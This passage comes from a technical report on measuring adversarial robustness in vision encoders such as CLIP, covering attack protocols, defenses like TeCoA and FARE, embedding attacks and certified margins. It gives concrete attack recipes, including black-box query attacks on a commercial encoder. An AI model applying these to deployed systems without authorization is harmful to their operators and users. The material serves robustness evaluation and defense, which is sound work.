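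A large scale λ causes trouble only through rounding. In single precision at λ = 100, once the correct class leads by about 0.17 in cosine, its probability rounds to exactly 1 and the loss to 0. The term that pushes the image away from the correct class then disappears, and APGD can no longer detect whether a step raised the loss. In half precision, which people often use to save memory, this rounding already happens at a lead of about 0.08. The terms that pull the image towards the closest rival classes may remain, so the attack can still succeed, but it is weaker than it should be.

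With only two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient simplifies to λp_r(∇c_r − ∇c_y), where r is the wrong class and y is the correct one. Changing the scale λ therefore changes the gradient's length but not its direction, and the signs of its components stay the same unless rounding turns the gradient into zero.

DLR and FAB avoid this problem because λ cancels in both. Targeted DLR also targets one rival class at a time, even if the model gives that class very little probability. An evaluation that uses only cross-entropy should use the model's own λ, and it would be sensible to try a few other values as well and keep the lowest robust accuracy.

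Published formulas don't reliably show which scale an attack used. Schlarmann and colleagues write the logits as bare cosines and use them directly in the cross-entropy loss. If that formula were literal, then with 1,000 classes, even an image with a cosine of 1 for the correct class and −1 for every other class would get a probability of only 0.7% for the correct class. The formula is therefore probably shorthand that omits the scale. The code by Xing and colleagues, which builds on the code for an earlier training method called TeCoA, multiplies the cosines by CLIP's learned scale before running its attacks.

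### TeCoA, FARE and the 2024 protocol

TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) uses the prompt classifier to train a more robust encoder. *Understanding and Benchmarking Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Foundation Models* (Mao, Geng and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem TeCoA is meant to solve as a catch-22, since CLIP is vulnerable without adversarial training but loses its ability to recognize new classes after ordinary adversarial training.

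TeCoA trains on ImageNet photographs and the text prompts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each batch, PGD alters the photographs to raise the cross-entropy loss. The training step then updates the image encoder to lower the loss on the altered photographs, leaving the text encoder unchanged. Mao and colleagues' example command uses a perturbation bound of 1/255 and two PGD steps.

In their benchmark, text guidance made adversarial training much more effective. The undefended ViT-B/32 version of CLIP had 64.56% clean accuracy and 6.57% robust accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training raised robust accuracy only to 10.62% and cut clean accuracy to 18.49%. TeCoA, which uses text guidance, reached 38.18% robust accuracy with 55.97% clean accuracy. The 6.57% figure probably overstates undefended CLIP's robustness, since the same version had only 0.3% robust accuracy when Schlarmann and colleagues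 attacked it at 1/255 on a somewhat different set of datasets.

Schlarmann and colleagues introduced a stronger test in 2024 that some later papers adopted. They ran APGD with cross-entropy and then APGD with targeted DLR, for 100 iterations each, on 1,000 images from each dataset. Mao and colleagues had used the weaker untargeted DLR. The datasets were ImageNet and 13 others that the encoders had not trained on, ranging from cars and flowers to satellite images. One of the 13, PCAM, has medical images in only two classes, and DLR needs at least three, so they used only the cross-entropy attack on it. Leaving out DLR should weaken the test very little, since the direction of the cross-entropy gradient is reliable with two classes.

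The test leaves out FAB and Square Attack. Judging by Melis and colleagues' results for image classifiers, leaving them out is probably harmless when testing adversarially trained encoders, but it would not be safe when testing a defense that might obfuscate its gradients.

The table gives results in percent for ViT-L/14, a larger version of CLIP. FARE is Schlarmann and colleagues' own training method, which uses no labels or prompts and keeps the embeddings of attacked images close to the original model's embeddings of the clean images. The number after each name is the training bound in units of 1/255, so TeCoA-4 was trained at 4/255.

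| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 others, clean | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA-2 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE-2 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA-4 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE-4 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

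Undefended CLIP fails completely at both bounds. Fine-tuning it for two epochs on ImageNet takes about 0.2% of the compute used for CLIP's original training. This raises average robust accuracy on the other datasets to over 40% at 2/255, but lowers clean accuracy on them by 6 to 19 points.

FARE-4's 0.5-point lead over TeCoA-4 at 4/255 is weak evidence that it is more robust, because with 1,000 images per dataset, the standard error of each 13-dataset average is about 0.4 points. Nearly all of the lead comes from PCAM, where FARE-4 has 50.2% robust accuracy and TeCoA-4 has 44.0%. FARE-4 scores 50.0% on clean PCAM images, the same as a classifier that always gives one answer. Attacks can't lower the accuracy of such a classifier, but it is useless for telling the classes apart. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% for FARE-4 and 30.9% for TeCoA-4. FARE-4's leads of 3.6 points at 2/255 and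 6.9 points in clean accuracy are more solid.

Results were similar for smaller encoders. Schlarmann and colleagues also released four pairs of models trained at 4/255, with different architectures and original training data. In all four pairs, FARE had higher clean accuracy, by 4 to 7 points, and TeCoA was more robust at 4/255, by about 2 to 3 points. The choice of base model mattered more than the choice of method. A TeCoA version of ConvNeXt-B, a much smaller network than ViT-L/14, kept 31.8% accuracy at 4/255, almost the same as TeCoA-4.

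### Results since 2024

*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, July 2026) reported higher averages on the same 13 datasets with a method called CARE. It trains two copies of CLIP's image encoder side by side, one with TeCoA's loss and the other with FARE's. An extra term in each loss pulls the two copies' outputs on clean images towards each other. After every training step, CARE blends the weights of both copies into a third encoder, which is the one people would use.

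With ViT-L/14, CARE trained at 2/255 averaged 48.1% accuracy under attack at 2/255, and CARE trained at 4/255 averaged 34.5% at 4/255. The best previous figures in the comparison were 45.9% and 32.4%, both from FARE-4. CARE's lead at 4/255 is more convincing than FARE-4's was, because it grows from 2.1 to 3.5 points without PCAM. It grows because CARE does better than chance on clean PCAM images, so attacks can lower its accuracy there.

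Nguyen and colleagues say they used AutoAttack, also on 1,000 images per dataset. Their figures for CLIP, TeCoA and FARE are identical to the 2024 figures, so they apparently reused them. If they ran all four parts of AutoAttack on CARE, its test was harder than the older encoders' test, and its true lead may be larger than reported.

They compared the methods more fairly on the smaller ViT-B/32, where they retrained every encoder on ImageNet at 4/255. The comparison included PMG and TGA, which extend TeCoA with further loss terms and which their inventors had tested only at 1/255. At 4/255, the averages over the 13 datasets were 23.0% for TeCoA, 23.3% for TGA, 23.5% for FARE, 24.0% for PMG and 25.6% for CARE. Under equal conditions, several years of new training methods raised the average by less than three points.

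Other recent results are hard to compare with these because "AutoAttack" can mean quite different tests. *OCRT* (2025) follows the 2024 protocol, including targeted DLR. The code by Xing and colleagues uses the name AutoAttack for a test that runs only APGD with cross-entropy and with untargeted DLR. Its example command runs neither of these and tests with ten PGD steps at 1/255. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) uses AutoAttack's version for randomized models, which also has only cross-entropy and untargeted DLR. That version averages many gradients to cancel out randomness, which adds nothing for an ordinary encoder because its gradient is the same every time. Tests without targeted DLR are weaker than the 2024 protocol, so a higher score on one of them doesn't show that an encoder is more robust.

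### How the class list changes the result

Robust accuracy measured this way depends on both the encoder and the class list. Adding a class can never raise the true robust accuracy, because every altered image that already fooled the classifier will still fool it, and the attacker gains another wrong class to target. An evaluator could make almost any encoder look better by using fewer, more distinct classes.

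FARE-4's accuracy under attack at 4/255 varies widely between datasets. It falls from a clean accuracy of 96.0% to 74.4% on STL-10, which has ten broad categories, from 63.8% to 12.7% on a dataset of car models, and from 22.0% to 2.6% on one of aircraft types. Lower clean accuracy explains part of the difference, but FARE-4 also keeps only 20% of its clean accuracy on cars and 12% on aircraft, compared with 78% on STL-10. Presumably the details that separate two similar aircraft are easier to disturb than those that separate a bird from a truck.

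Training against one class list can improve robustness on the dataset it comes from without improving it on others. TeCoA-4 leads FARE-4 by 11 points on ImageNet at 4/255 but has no lead on the other datasets. When Schlarmann and colleagues retrained TeCoA on ViT-B/32 at 1/255, using ten PGD steps instead of two and fewer epochs, robust accuracy at that bound rose from 35.8% to 53.2% on ImageNet but stayed at 38.2% on average across the other 13 datasets. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the copy trained with TeCoA's loss reached 49.4% on ImageNet at 4/255, 5.1 points above TeCoA-4, but 28.4% on the other datasets, 3.5 points below it.

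TeCoA's robustness extends beyond ImageNet. Under attack at 4/255, TeCoA-4 keeps 59% of its clean accuracy on ImageNet, and the ratio of its average robust accuracy to its average clean accuracy on the other datasets is also 59%. Its loss on those datasets is mainly in clean accuracy, which averages 54.2%, compared with 73.1% for undefended CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues attribute this to training with a fixed set of text embeddings, which can badly distort an image's position relative to any other text. An ImageNet score therefore overstates how useful such an encoder will be elsewhere, and a test on unfamiliar classes should report both clean and robust accuracy.

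Developers have mostly responded by making their defenses less dependent on a single list of class names. FARE uses no class names, and CARE combines training with and without them. *AdvFLYP* (2026) replaces the list with one million image-text pairs from the internet, so the encoder trains on varied captions, as CLIP originally did. This seems a natural way to avoid fitting the encoder to 1,000 particular names, although captions can't cover every class a later user may choose.

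Attack images made with one list of classes can also fool an encoder choosing from another, even when the second list is familiar from training. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) built attacks against broader categories, such as "equine" instead of "horse" or "zebra", and found that TeCoA, PMG and FARE were susceptible to the resulting images when choosing between the ordinary classes. The paper attributes this to training only on the narrow classes and proposes training on both levels. That explanation fits TeCoA and PMG but can't fully explain the result for FARE, which trained on no classes. When evaluating an encoder, attack images made with one list are therefore worth trying on another. Fort's early experiment, in which an image altered to look like a "dog" to CLIP also matched "hound", had already suggested that such images would often transfer.

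### Image resolution

Resolution affects the result even if the encoder, the class list and ε stay the same. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked most datasets at 224 by 224 pixels but attacked CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 at their original, smaller sizes. A CIFAR image is 32 by 32 pixels, so the attacker has 3,072 values to set. The enlarged image that enters the encoder has 150,528 values, 49 times as many. Each original pixel affects a patch of roughly 7 by 7 pixels in the enlarged image, and the attacker can't adjust the pixels in that patch separately.

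Attacking the enlarged image would probably give lower robust accuracy, since the attacker could make finer changes. Attacking at the original size is realistic if the attacker uploads a small file that the system then enlarges, while attacking at the enlarged size is realistic if the attacker can upload a full-size file. FARE-4's 34.6% on CIFAR-10 is therefore not directly comparable with a result from an attack at 224 by 224 pixels, because the two results assume different threat models.

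### Changing the prompts

Changing the prompts can change the measured robustness even if the encoder stays the same. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) used this as a defense in *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*. They ran PGD on training images to move the image embeddings away from their clean positions, and stored the results. Then they replaced the usual words around each class name with 32 adjustable vectors, which they tuned until the prompts matched the displaced embeddings of the correct class. Neither encoder's weights changed, but the model recognized attacked images considerably better with the tuned prompts than with handwritten ones.

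Their threat model gives the attacker both encoders but not the tuned prompts, so part of the robustness gain comes from keeping the prompts secret. A white-box attacker would put the tuned prompts into W and rerun the attack. Most of the improvement might then vanish, because the image encoder is as easy to manipulate as before. Tests of such a defense have to generate attacks using the prompts it classifies with, because the standard prompts form a different last layer.

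All of these tests assume that the attacker can't alter the prompts. That is reasonable when the evaluator writes them, but some systems let users supply the text. In those systems, the attacker can change the rows of W as well as the image embedding, so robust accuracy measured with fixed prompts no longer bounds what a text attack can do. *Robustness in Both Domains* shows that the text encoder is vulnerable too and proposes LEAF, an adversarial fine-tuning method for the text encoder that can be combined with a robust image encoder.

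## Attacks on the embedding itself

An evaluator who doesn't want the result to depend on a class list can leave out the head and attack the embedding directly. The attacker then looks for the image z that solves

maximise ‖φ(z) − φ(x)‖² subject to ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

where x is the clean image. This objective works for any differentiable encoder and any unlabelled photograph.

### Choosing what to maximise

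Squared distance grows when the embedding changes direction or length, so it suits heads that use the embedding without normalizing it, such as LLaVA. Cosine distance, 1 − cos(φ(z), φ(x)), ignores length and suits zero-shot classifiers and similarity search. For embeddings of length 1 the two are equivalent, because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v), as Schlarmann and colleagues note. In the toy example, attack A reduced the cosine similarity to 0.64, so the squared distance is 2 − 2(0.64) = 0.72.

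Cosine similarity can mislead when all of an encoder's embeddings point roughly the same way. Suppose two unrelated photographs have the embeddings (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. If the average embedding is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine similarity of −1. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues subtract the average embedding before minimising the cosine similarity, because some encoders' embeddings are not centred on the origin.

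An attacker can also move an embedding toward a target t, the embedding of another image or of a text, by minimising ‖φ(z) − t‖² or maximising cos(φ(z), t). This suits impersonation, or making an image appear in the results for a chosen query. Reaching a target is harder than moving away in any direction, so a failed targeted attack is weak evidence of robustness.

The last choice is which output to attack. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into small squares and produces one vector for each, called a *patch token*. It also produces a *class token* that summarises the whole image. Classification heads often use only the class token. Segmentation heads, which label every pixel, need the patch tokens, and LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use them too. An evaluator who doesn't know what people will build on the encoder should probably attack both.

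### The zero gradient at the clean image

The obvious way to run this attack is to start at the clean image, and it fails completely. To see why, let J(z) be the Jacobian of the encoder at z. This is the table of numbers that gives, for every entry of the embedding and every pixel value, how fast the entry changes as the pixel value increases. A small change h in the image changes the embedding by about J(z)h, and therefore changes the squared distance by about 2(φ(z) − φ(x))ᵀJ(z)h. The gradient is

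∇‖φ(z) − φ(x)‖² = 2 J(z)ᵀ (φ(z) − φ(x))

At z = x, where the distance is smallest, the term in brackets is zero, so the whole gradient is zero, however fragile the encoder is. PGD started there therefore returns the clean image after any number of iterations, and the evaluator records a distance of 0, as if the encoder were perfectly robust.

Cosine distance has the same problem, but in practice rounding errors often leave tiny nonzero entries in the computed gradient. The sign function turns these into full-sized steps in arbitrary directions, which gives the attack an accidental random start. Pulfer and colleagues' pseudocode starts at the clean image and doesn't take the sign, so in exact arithmetic it would never move. Their attacks worked, so their runs must have left the starting point somehow.

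An attack that maximises the distance from φ(x) needs a reliable way to move away from the clean image. Petrov and Kwiatkowska start their iterated attack from a random point, changing each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε. For their single-step attack, they compare the image's embedding with that of a slightly noisy copy. Any reference other than φ(x) also works, such as the embedding of the mirrored photograph, but the attack should switch back to φ(x) after the first step so that it doesn't keep maximising the distance from the wrong point. Targeted attacks avoid the problem because the clean embedding is already some distance from the target.

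### The directions that the encoder stretches most

Calculus also gives an idea of where the attack goes after it leaves the clean image. Write δ for the change z − x and J for the Jacobian at x. When δ is small, φ(x + δ) is close to φ(x) + Jδ, so

‖φ(z) − φ(x)‖² ≈ ‖Jδ‖² = (z − x)ᵀ JᵀJ (z − x)

The attack is therefore looking for the change that the encoder stretches most. Take an image with two pixel values and an embedding with two entries:

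J = [2 1; 1 2], JᵀJ = [5 4; 4 5]

Raising both pixel values by ε moves the embedding by (3ε, 3ε), a squared distance of 18ε². Raising the first pixel value by ε and lowering the second by ε moves it by (ε, −ε), a squared distance of 2ε². Both changes are the same size in pixel space, but raising both values moves the embedding three times as far.

The best small change under an ℓ2 bound is along the top singular vector of J, the direction that J stretches most. Under an ℓ∞ bound, the best small change is at a corner of the allowed range, where every pixel value has moved by the full ε. An image with 150,528 values has far too many corners to check, so the attack follows gradients instead, and its result depends on its starting point.

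The small example shows this. From the starting point δ = (0.40ε, −0.10ε), the gradient is proportional to (1.6, 1.1). Both components are positive, so the attack goes to the best corner, (ε, ε). From (0.50ε, −0.45ε), the gradient is proportional to (0.70, −0.25), so the attack goes to (ε, −ε). The gradient there is proportional to (1, −1), which points out of the allowed range, so the attack stays at that corner, where the squared distance is only one ninth of its value at (ε, ε). One random start is enough to move the attack away from the clean image, but we need several to be reasonably confident that it has found a large distance.

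In this approximation, δ and −δ also give the same distance but move the embedding in opposite directions. A head may well make a mistake in only one of those directions, which is one reason distance alone may not predict task failure. The approximation becomes rough at realistic values of ε because the Jacobian changes with the image. PGD accounts for this by recomputing the gradient at every step.

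### An APGD-style embedding attack

In published work, Schlarmann and colleagues ran APGD for 100 steps with squared distance as the loss to measure how far embeddings move. The procedure below adds restarts and a final check. The full procedure was put together for this report and is not an established protocol.

1. Compute the reference r = φ(x) once and keep it fixed.
2. Change each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε, then clip the result to the valid range of pixel values.
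3. Run APGD for 100 iterations with the loss ‖φ(z) − r‖².
4. Keep the image with the largest distance found at any iteration.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 from four more random starts and keep the best of the five images.
6. Round the pixel values to whole levels and measure the distance again.

Pulfer and colleagues saved their attacked images as ordinary files and reloaded them before measuring anything. This step matters because such files can't store fractional pixel values.

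Unlike AutoAttack, which stops working on an image as soon as the classifier gets it wrong, this attack must run the full computation on every image because no output counts as an error. The distance it finds is a *lower* bound on the largest possible distance, since a better attack might move the embedding further, whereas AutoAttack's robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A small measured distance is therefore suspicious, just as a high robust accuracy is for a classifier.

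### The FARE training loss

FARE, the label-free alternative to TeCoA, turns an embedding attack into a training method. Its loss for an image x is

L(φ, x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖² over all z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here φ₀ is the frozen original CLIP encoder, and φ is the copy being trained. For each batch of images, ten PGD steps raise the distance, and then a weight update to φ lowers it.

If the loss compared φ(z) with φ(x), the encoder could minimize it by giving every image the same embedding, which would be useless. The fixed reference φ₀(x) prevents this. It also keeps the clean embeddings close to the original ones. The clean image is one of the allowed versions z, so the loss can be small only if φ(x) is close to φ₀(x). Schlarmann and colleagues could therefore put the new encoder into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo without retraining either. The zero-gradient trap appears at the start of training,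 when φ and φ₀ are identical, but disappears once the weights have changed.

Some details of the loss seem not to matter much. The loss uses only the class token, although LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use all the tokens. Including the other tokens took more memory and computation and brought no improvement. In a test on the smaller ViT-B/32, replacing the squared distance with the sum of absolute differences left average robust accuracy at 4/255 on the 13 datasets outside ImageNet unchanged at 21.9%.

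Schlarmann and colleagues then measured the distance from the original CLIP embedding on 500 ImageNet photographs, before and after a 100-step APGD attack at 4/255. The table gives the mean squared distances.

| Encoder | Clean photographs | Attacked photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA-2 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| FARE-2 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| TeCoA-4 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE-4 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

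TeCoA-4's embeddings are already 292.7 away from CLIP's before any attack, because its training never required them to stay in place. Its figure under attack combines this shift with the effect of the attack, so the fourfold difference between TeCoA-4 and FARE-4 doesn't mean that FARE-4 is four times as stable. Subtracting the initial shift doesn't isolate the attack's effect, because squared distances add up only when the movements are at right angles.

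Taking square roots gives distances from the reference, which limit how far the attack could have moved the embeddings. TeCoA-4's embeddings are typically 17.1 from the reference when clean and 18.3 when attacked. The attack may have moved them by as little as 1.2, if it pushed them straight outwards, or by as much as 35.4, if it moved them to the opposite side of the reference. For FARE-4 the corresponding limits are 2.2 and 15.9. Either encoder could therefore be the more stable around its own clean embeddings. Finding out which would require rerunning the attack with each encoder's own φ(x) as the reference.

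The comparison with undefended CLIP is much clearer. CLIP's clean distance is zero, so the attack typically moved its embeddings by 30.1, about twice the most it can have moved FARE-4's. The table also shows that FARE-4 is a better drop-in replacement for CLIP than TeCoA-4, which is what FARE's training loss is designed to achieve. The table is not good evidence that FARE-4 is more robust as a classifier, and the two models had nearly equal robust accuracy at 4/255 when tested with prompts.

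### Comparing distances between encoders

Raw distances are even harder to compare between unrelated encoders. Multiplying all of an encoder's embeddings by 10 multiplies every squared distance by 100 but changes no cosine similarity and no nearest neighbour, so a squared distance of 80 could be small for one encoder and large for another.

Dividing each embedding by its length removes the overall scale, but it hides any change in length and doesn't remove differences in how widely encoders spread their embeddings. Comparing the attack's effect with the ordinary distances between unrelated photographs is more informative.

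Petrov and Kwiatkowska do this with the *universal quantile*. They embed many random pairs of clean photographs and report the share of pairs that are no further apart than the attacked embedding is from its clean position. A quantile of 70% means that the attack moved the embedding at least as far as the distance between the two photographs in 70% of the pairs. Rescaling the embeddings doesn't change the quantile, but the choice of photographs does, because a collection that contains only dogs has smaller typical distances than a varied one.

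They tested an ordinary supervised classifier's embedding layer and six encoders trained without labels, at ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 13/255). They also adversarially fine-tuned one encoder, MOCOv2, in three ways. The table shows median quantiles for some of these models after 5, 10 and 50 PGD iterations. Lower quantiles mean greater robustness.

| Encoder | 5 iterations | 10 iterations | 50 iterations |
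|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ResNet50 | 98.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| PixPro | 14.4% | 85.6% | 99.9% |
| SimCLR | 43.7% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| MOCOv2 | 65.1% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| MOCOv2, trained on targeted attacks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 75.4% |
| MOCOv2, trained on untargeted attacks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.4% |
| MOCOv2, trained on attacks on its own contrastive loss | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.4% |

PixPro looks far more robust than the supervised model after five iterations, but after 50, neither it nor any other encoder without adversarial training does better than that model. The three fine-tuned versions all look perfect after ten iterations but differ greatly after 50, which may still be too few for the strongest of them. An evaluator should add iterations until the distances stop growing.

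The quantile can't distinguish between encoders once they all reach 99.9%. It also doesn't reflect what lies near the attacked embedding, so Petrov and Kwiatkowska use two further measures that do. *Nearest-neighbour accuracy* is the share of attacked images whose closest clean image is still the original. *Breakaway risk* is the probability that an attacked image is closer to another randomly chosen image than to its original.

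For MOCOv2, nearest-neighbour accuracy was 0%, yet breakaway risk was only 0.25%. Every attacked image was therefore closer to some other photograph than to its original, but a randomly chosen photograph was almost never closer than the original. Together with the 99.9% quantile, this suggests that the attack pushes embeddings into a region with hardly any photographs. They end up very far from their originals and even further from most other images. The fine-tuned versions kept nearest-neighbour accuracies of 17%, 36% and 64%, in the order of the table.

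A targeted attack can be measured by the share of the starting distance to the target that remains. An attack that reduces the distance from 10 to 2 leaves 20%. After 50 iterations, the median share was 21% for MOCOv2 and 63% to 72% for its fine-tuned versions. A stricter test attacks two images towards each other and checks whether they overlap, meaning that the altered second image is closer to the original first image than the altered first image is. This happened for 92% of pairs with MOCOv2 and for none with the fine-tuned versions.

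These measures don't always put encoders in the same order, so it would be unwise to rank them by a single number. Among the encoders without adversarial training, AMDIM had the lowest overlap rate, 34%, but the highest breakaway risk.

### Attacks made without knowing the task

Pulfer and colleagues tested how much less effective an attack is when the attacker doesn't know the head. They attacked DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels, and fed its outputs to a classification head and a segmentation head they had trained on it. For comparison, they also ran task attacks, which use gradients through one of the heads. Every attack changed pixel values by a root mean square of about 2.5 levels, which corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels. The table gives the results for the smallest model, with segmentation scored by the overlap between the predicted and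 true regions.

| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Embedding attack, class token | 7.9 | 19.2 |
| Embedding attack, patch tokens | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Embedding attack, both | 2.0 | 13.3 |
| Task attack on classification | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Task attack on segmentation | 40.6 | 9.2 |

The embedding attack on patch tokens did almost as much damage to each task as the attack designed for that task. The segmentation attack, by contrast, left classification accuracy at 40.6%. Attacking the class token alone was the weakest of the three embedding attacks, even against classification. On the next larger model, the patch-token attack lowered the segmentation score to 7.5, while the segmentation attack lowered it only to 8.9. A task attacker can do everything an embedding attacker can, so the segmentation attack can't have been as strong as possible.

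The same approach worked on other tasks. On a benchmark for finding photographs of the same Oxford building, retrieval precision on the easy queries fell from 82.1% to 0.6% for the smallest DINOv2 model and from 85.2% to 7.4% for the largest. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes, fell from 55.95% to 0.03%. Pulfer and colleagues also attacked the image encoder of PaliGemma, a model that writes text about images, without running its language model. PaliGemma's captioning score fell from 131.4 to 16.4. Its accuracy on yes/no questions fell less, from 95.9% to 76.0%, perhaps because many such questions can be answered by guessing.

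None of these encoders had adversarial training. The results show that an embedding attack is enough to break an undefended encoder, but almost any competent attack would break one. They give less evidence about whether embedding attacks are nearly as effective as task attacks on a robust encoder, where the attacker can't waste much of the permitted change.

The attack images also seldom worked on a different encoder, even one from the same family. When developers adapted the attacked DINOv2 encoder with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, images made on the public version still reduced accuracy to 10.4%. After full fine-tuning, accuracy on the same images was 92.4%. An attacker who obtained the fine-tuned weights could still attack that encoder directly, so fine-tuning doesn't make it robust.

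An earlier attack, AdvEncoder (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023, *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*), trains a network to produce a single pattern that works on many images and can be added to any photograph. The attacker has the encoder but not its training data or the later task. The training loss pushes each altered image's embedding away from the original's and towards those of other images. This should help keep the altered embedding out of the empty regions that a pure distance attack can reach. Another loss term changes fine texture in the image, because Zhou and colleagues expected networks to depend heavily on texture.

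With ε = 10/255, the pattern's average success rate ranged from 67% to 83% across 14 encoders trained on ImageNet. A visible patch that covered 3% of the image reached 91% to 95%. Zhou and colleagues report that their attack also survived full fine-tuning of one encoder, unlike the images that Pulfer and colleagues made. The two experiments used different encoders, attacks and bounds, so it isn't clear why the results differ. One pattern for all images is a realistic threat because it is easy to reuse, but it is a poor test of robustness because an attack that adapts to each image has strictly more options.

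### Matching a chosen target

Targeted attacks on embeddings can cross from one kind of input to another. Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, attacked ImageBind and AudioCLIP, two open models that put images, sounds and text into a shared embedding space. They took 100 ImageNet photographs, assigned each a random wrong label and ran PGD for 7,500 iterations to minimise

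1 − cos(φ(z), ψ(t))

where t is the text of the wrong label. The table shows the results for ImageBind. "Success" means that the zero-shot classifier picked the chosen label, and for the unaltered photographs with their true labels it is simply the accuracy.

| Images and text | Success | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, true label | 67% | 0.29 |
| Unaltered, wrong label | 0% | 0.09 |
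| Attacked at 1/255, wrong label | 93% | 0.57 |
| Attacked at 4/255, wrong label | 100% | 0.87 |
| Attacked at 16/255, wrong label | 100% | 0.96 |

At a perturbation of 4/255, an altered photograph matches a false description three times as closely as genuine photographs match true ones. This is possible because these models don't place real images and their captions very close together, which leaves an attacker plenty of room to get closer. The attack could therefore stop much earlier and still succeed.

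The attack used only the encoders, but it also affected other programs. At 16/255, when an image generator drew pictures from the altered ImageBind embeddings, an independent classifier gave 64% of the pictures the attacker's label. The attack also worked on sound recordings, nearly all of which retrieved the attacker's chosen caption when the change was large enough.

Targeted matching is similar to a targeted attack on a zero-shot classifier, but its objective doesn't include the competing classes. The attack therefore doesn't depend on the class list. When the list is known, this can be inefficient, because the attacker may keep moving the embedding toward the target long after the classifier has started choosing the target class.

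### Embedding attacks that use only queries

Some companies sell access to an encoder without releasing its weights. Their customers receive the embedding of each image they send, so an attacker can measure distances between embeddings but can't compute gradients. One could build an untargeted version of Square Attack for this setting by storing the clean image's embedding r and running the usual search, keeping each change only if it increases the distance from r. This search uses no gradients, so the zero-gradient trap doesn't affect it, and it is a useful check on the APGD version even when the weights are available.

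A targeted version is published practice. Zhang and colleagues ran Square Attack with similarity to a target text as the score, adding a term meant to push the image away from the texts of other labels. In their printed formula, this second term has the wrong sign and would pull the image towards those labels. Anyone who implements the attack should minimise

−cos(φ(z), ψ(t)) + log Σ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(y)))

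with the sum running over the other labels y.

At 16/255, the attack succeeded on 98% of images for ImageBind, with an average of 18,942 queries, and on 100% for AudioCLIP, with an average of 4,112. AutoAttack's usual limit of 5,000 queries would probably have made ImageBind look much safer than it is. How close an embedding has to come to its target depends on the model that uses it. The runs above stopped as soon as the zero-shot classifier gave the target label, when the average similarity for ImageBind was only 0.26. At that similarity, none of the image generator's pictures were classified as the target. With the full 100,000 queries, similarity rose to 0.37 and 38% of the generated pictures were classified as the target.

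Zhang and colleagues also attacked Titan, a commercial encoder whose weights Amazon keeps private. Starting from scratch, the search succeeded on 30% of images, at about $1.26 each. Starting from images first optimised on public encoders, it succeeded on 42%, although only 3% of those images had worked without further queries. With 50 test images, the difference is only six images, so the benefit of optimising on public encoders first is uncertain.

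## Whether a stable embedding protects the tasks built on it

If embedding attacks could show that an encoder is robust, one test would cover every use of it. The reasoning has three steps:

1. No permitted change to the image moves its embedding by more than some distance η.
2. No head changes its decision when the embedding moves by η or less.
3. Therefore no permitted change to the image alters any decision.

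The logic is valid, so proving the first two steps would prove the third for every possible attack. But step 2 is false for heads in general, because one can always build a head whose decision boundary passes right next to a given embedding. It can hold only for a particular head and a particular image. Step 1 needs an upper limit on how far the embedding can move, which attacks can't establish.

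### How far an embedding can move before the decision changes

For a zero-shot classifier, a short calculation gives the movement that a decision can tolerate. Let u be the clean image embedding, u′ the embedding after an attack, and w_y and w_k the prompt embeddings of the correct class and a rival, all scaled to length 1. The margin is m = (w_y − w_k) · u. The correct class stays ahead of the rival as long as

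‖u′ − u‖ < m / ‖w_y − w_k‖

To prove this, write the new margin as the old one plus a change:

(w_y − w_k) · u′ = m + (w_y − w_k) · (u′ − u)

The dot product of two vectors is at least minus the product of their lengths, so the new margin is at least m − ‖w_y − w_k‖ ‖u′ − u‖, which is positive whenever the condition holds.

Suppose the two prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Their squared distance is 2 − 2(0.8) = 0.4, so they are 0.632 apart. A margin of 0.05 then tolerates a movement of 0.05/0.632 = 0.079, which leaves the embedding with a cosine similarity of about 0.997 to its clean position. That is a rotation of only 4.5 degrees. Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, derive the same limit directly as a cosine:

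√( 1 − m² / (2(1 − ρ)) )

where ρ is the similarity between the two prompts. With the numbers above, it also gives 0.997.

The toy pet sorter is consistent with the rule. Its prompts are 1.41 apart and its margin is 0.20, so its answer is guaranteed to stay the same if the embedding moves by less than 0.141. Attack B moved the embedding by 0.149 and changed the answer. Attack A moved it by 0.85, six times the limit, and the answer stayed the same. The answer can therefore stay the same beyond the limit, but it is no longer guaranteed to.

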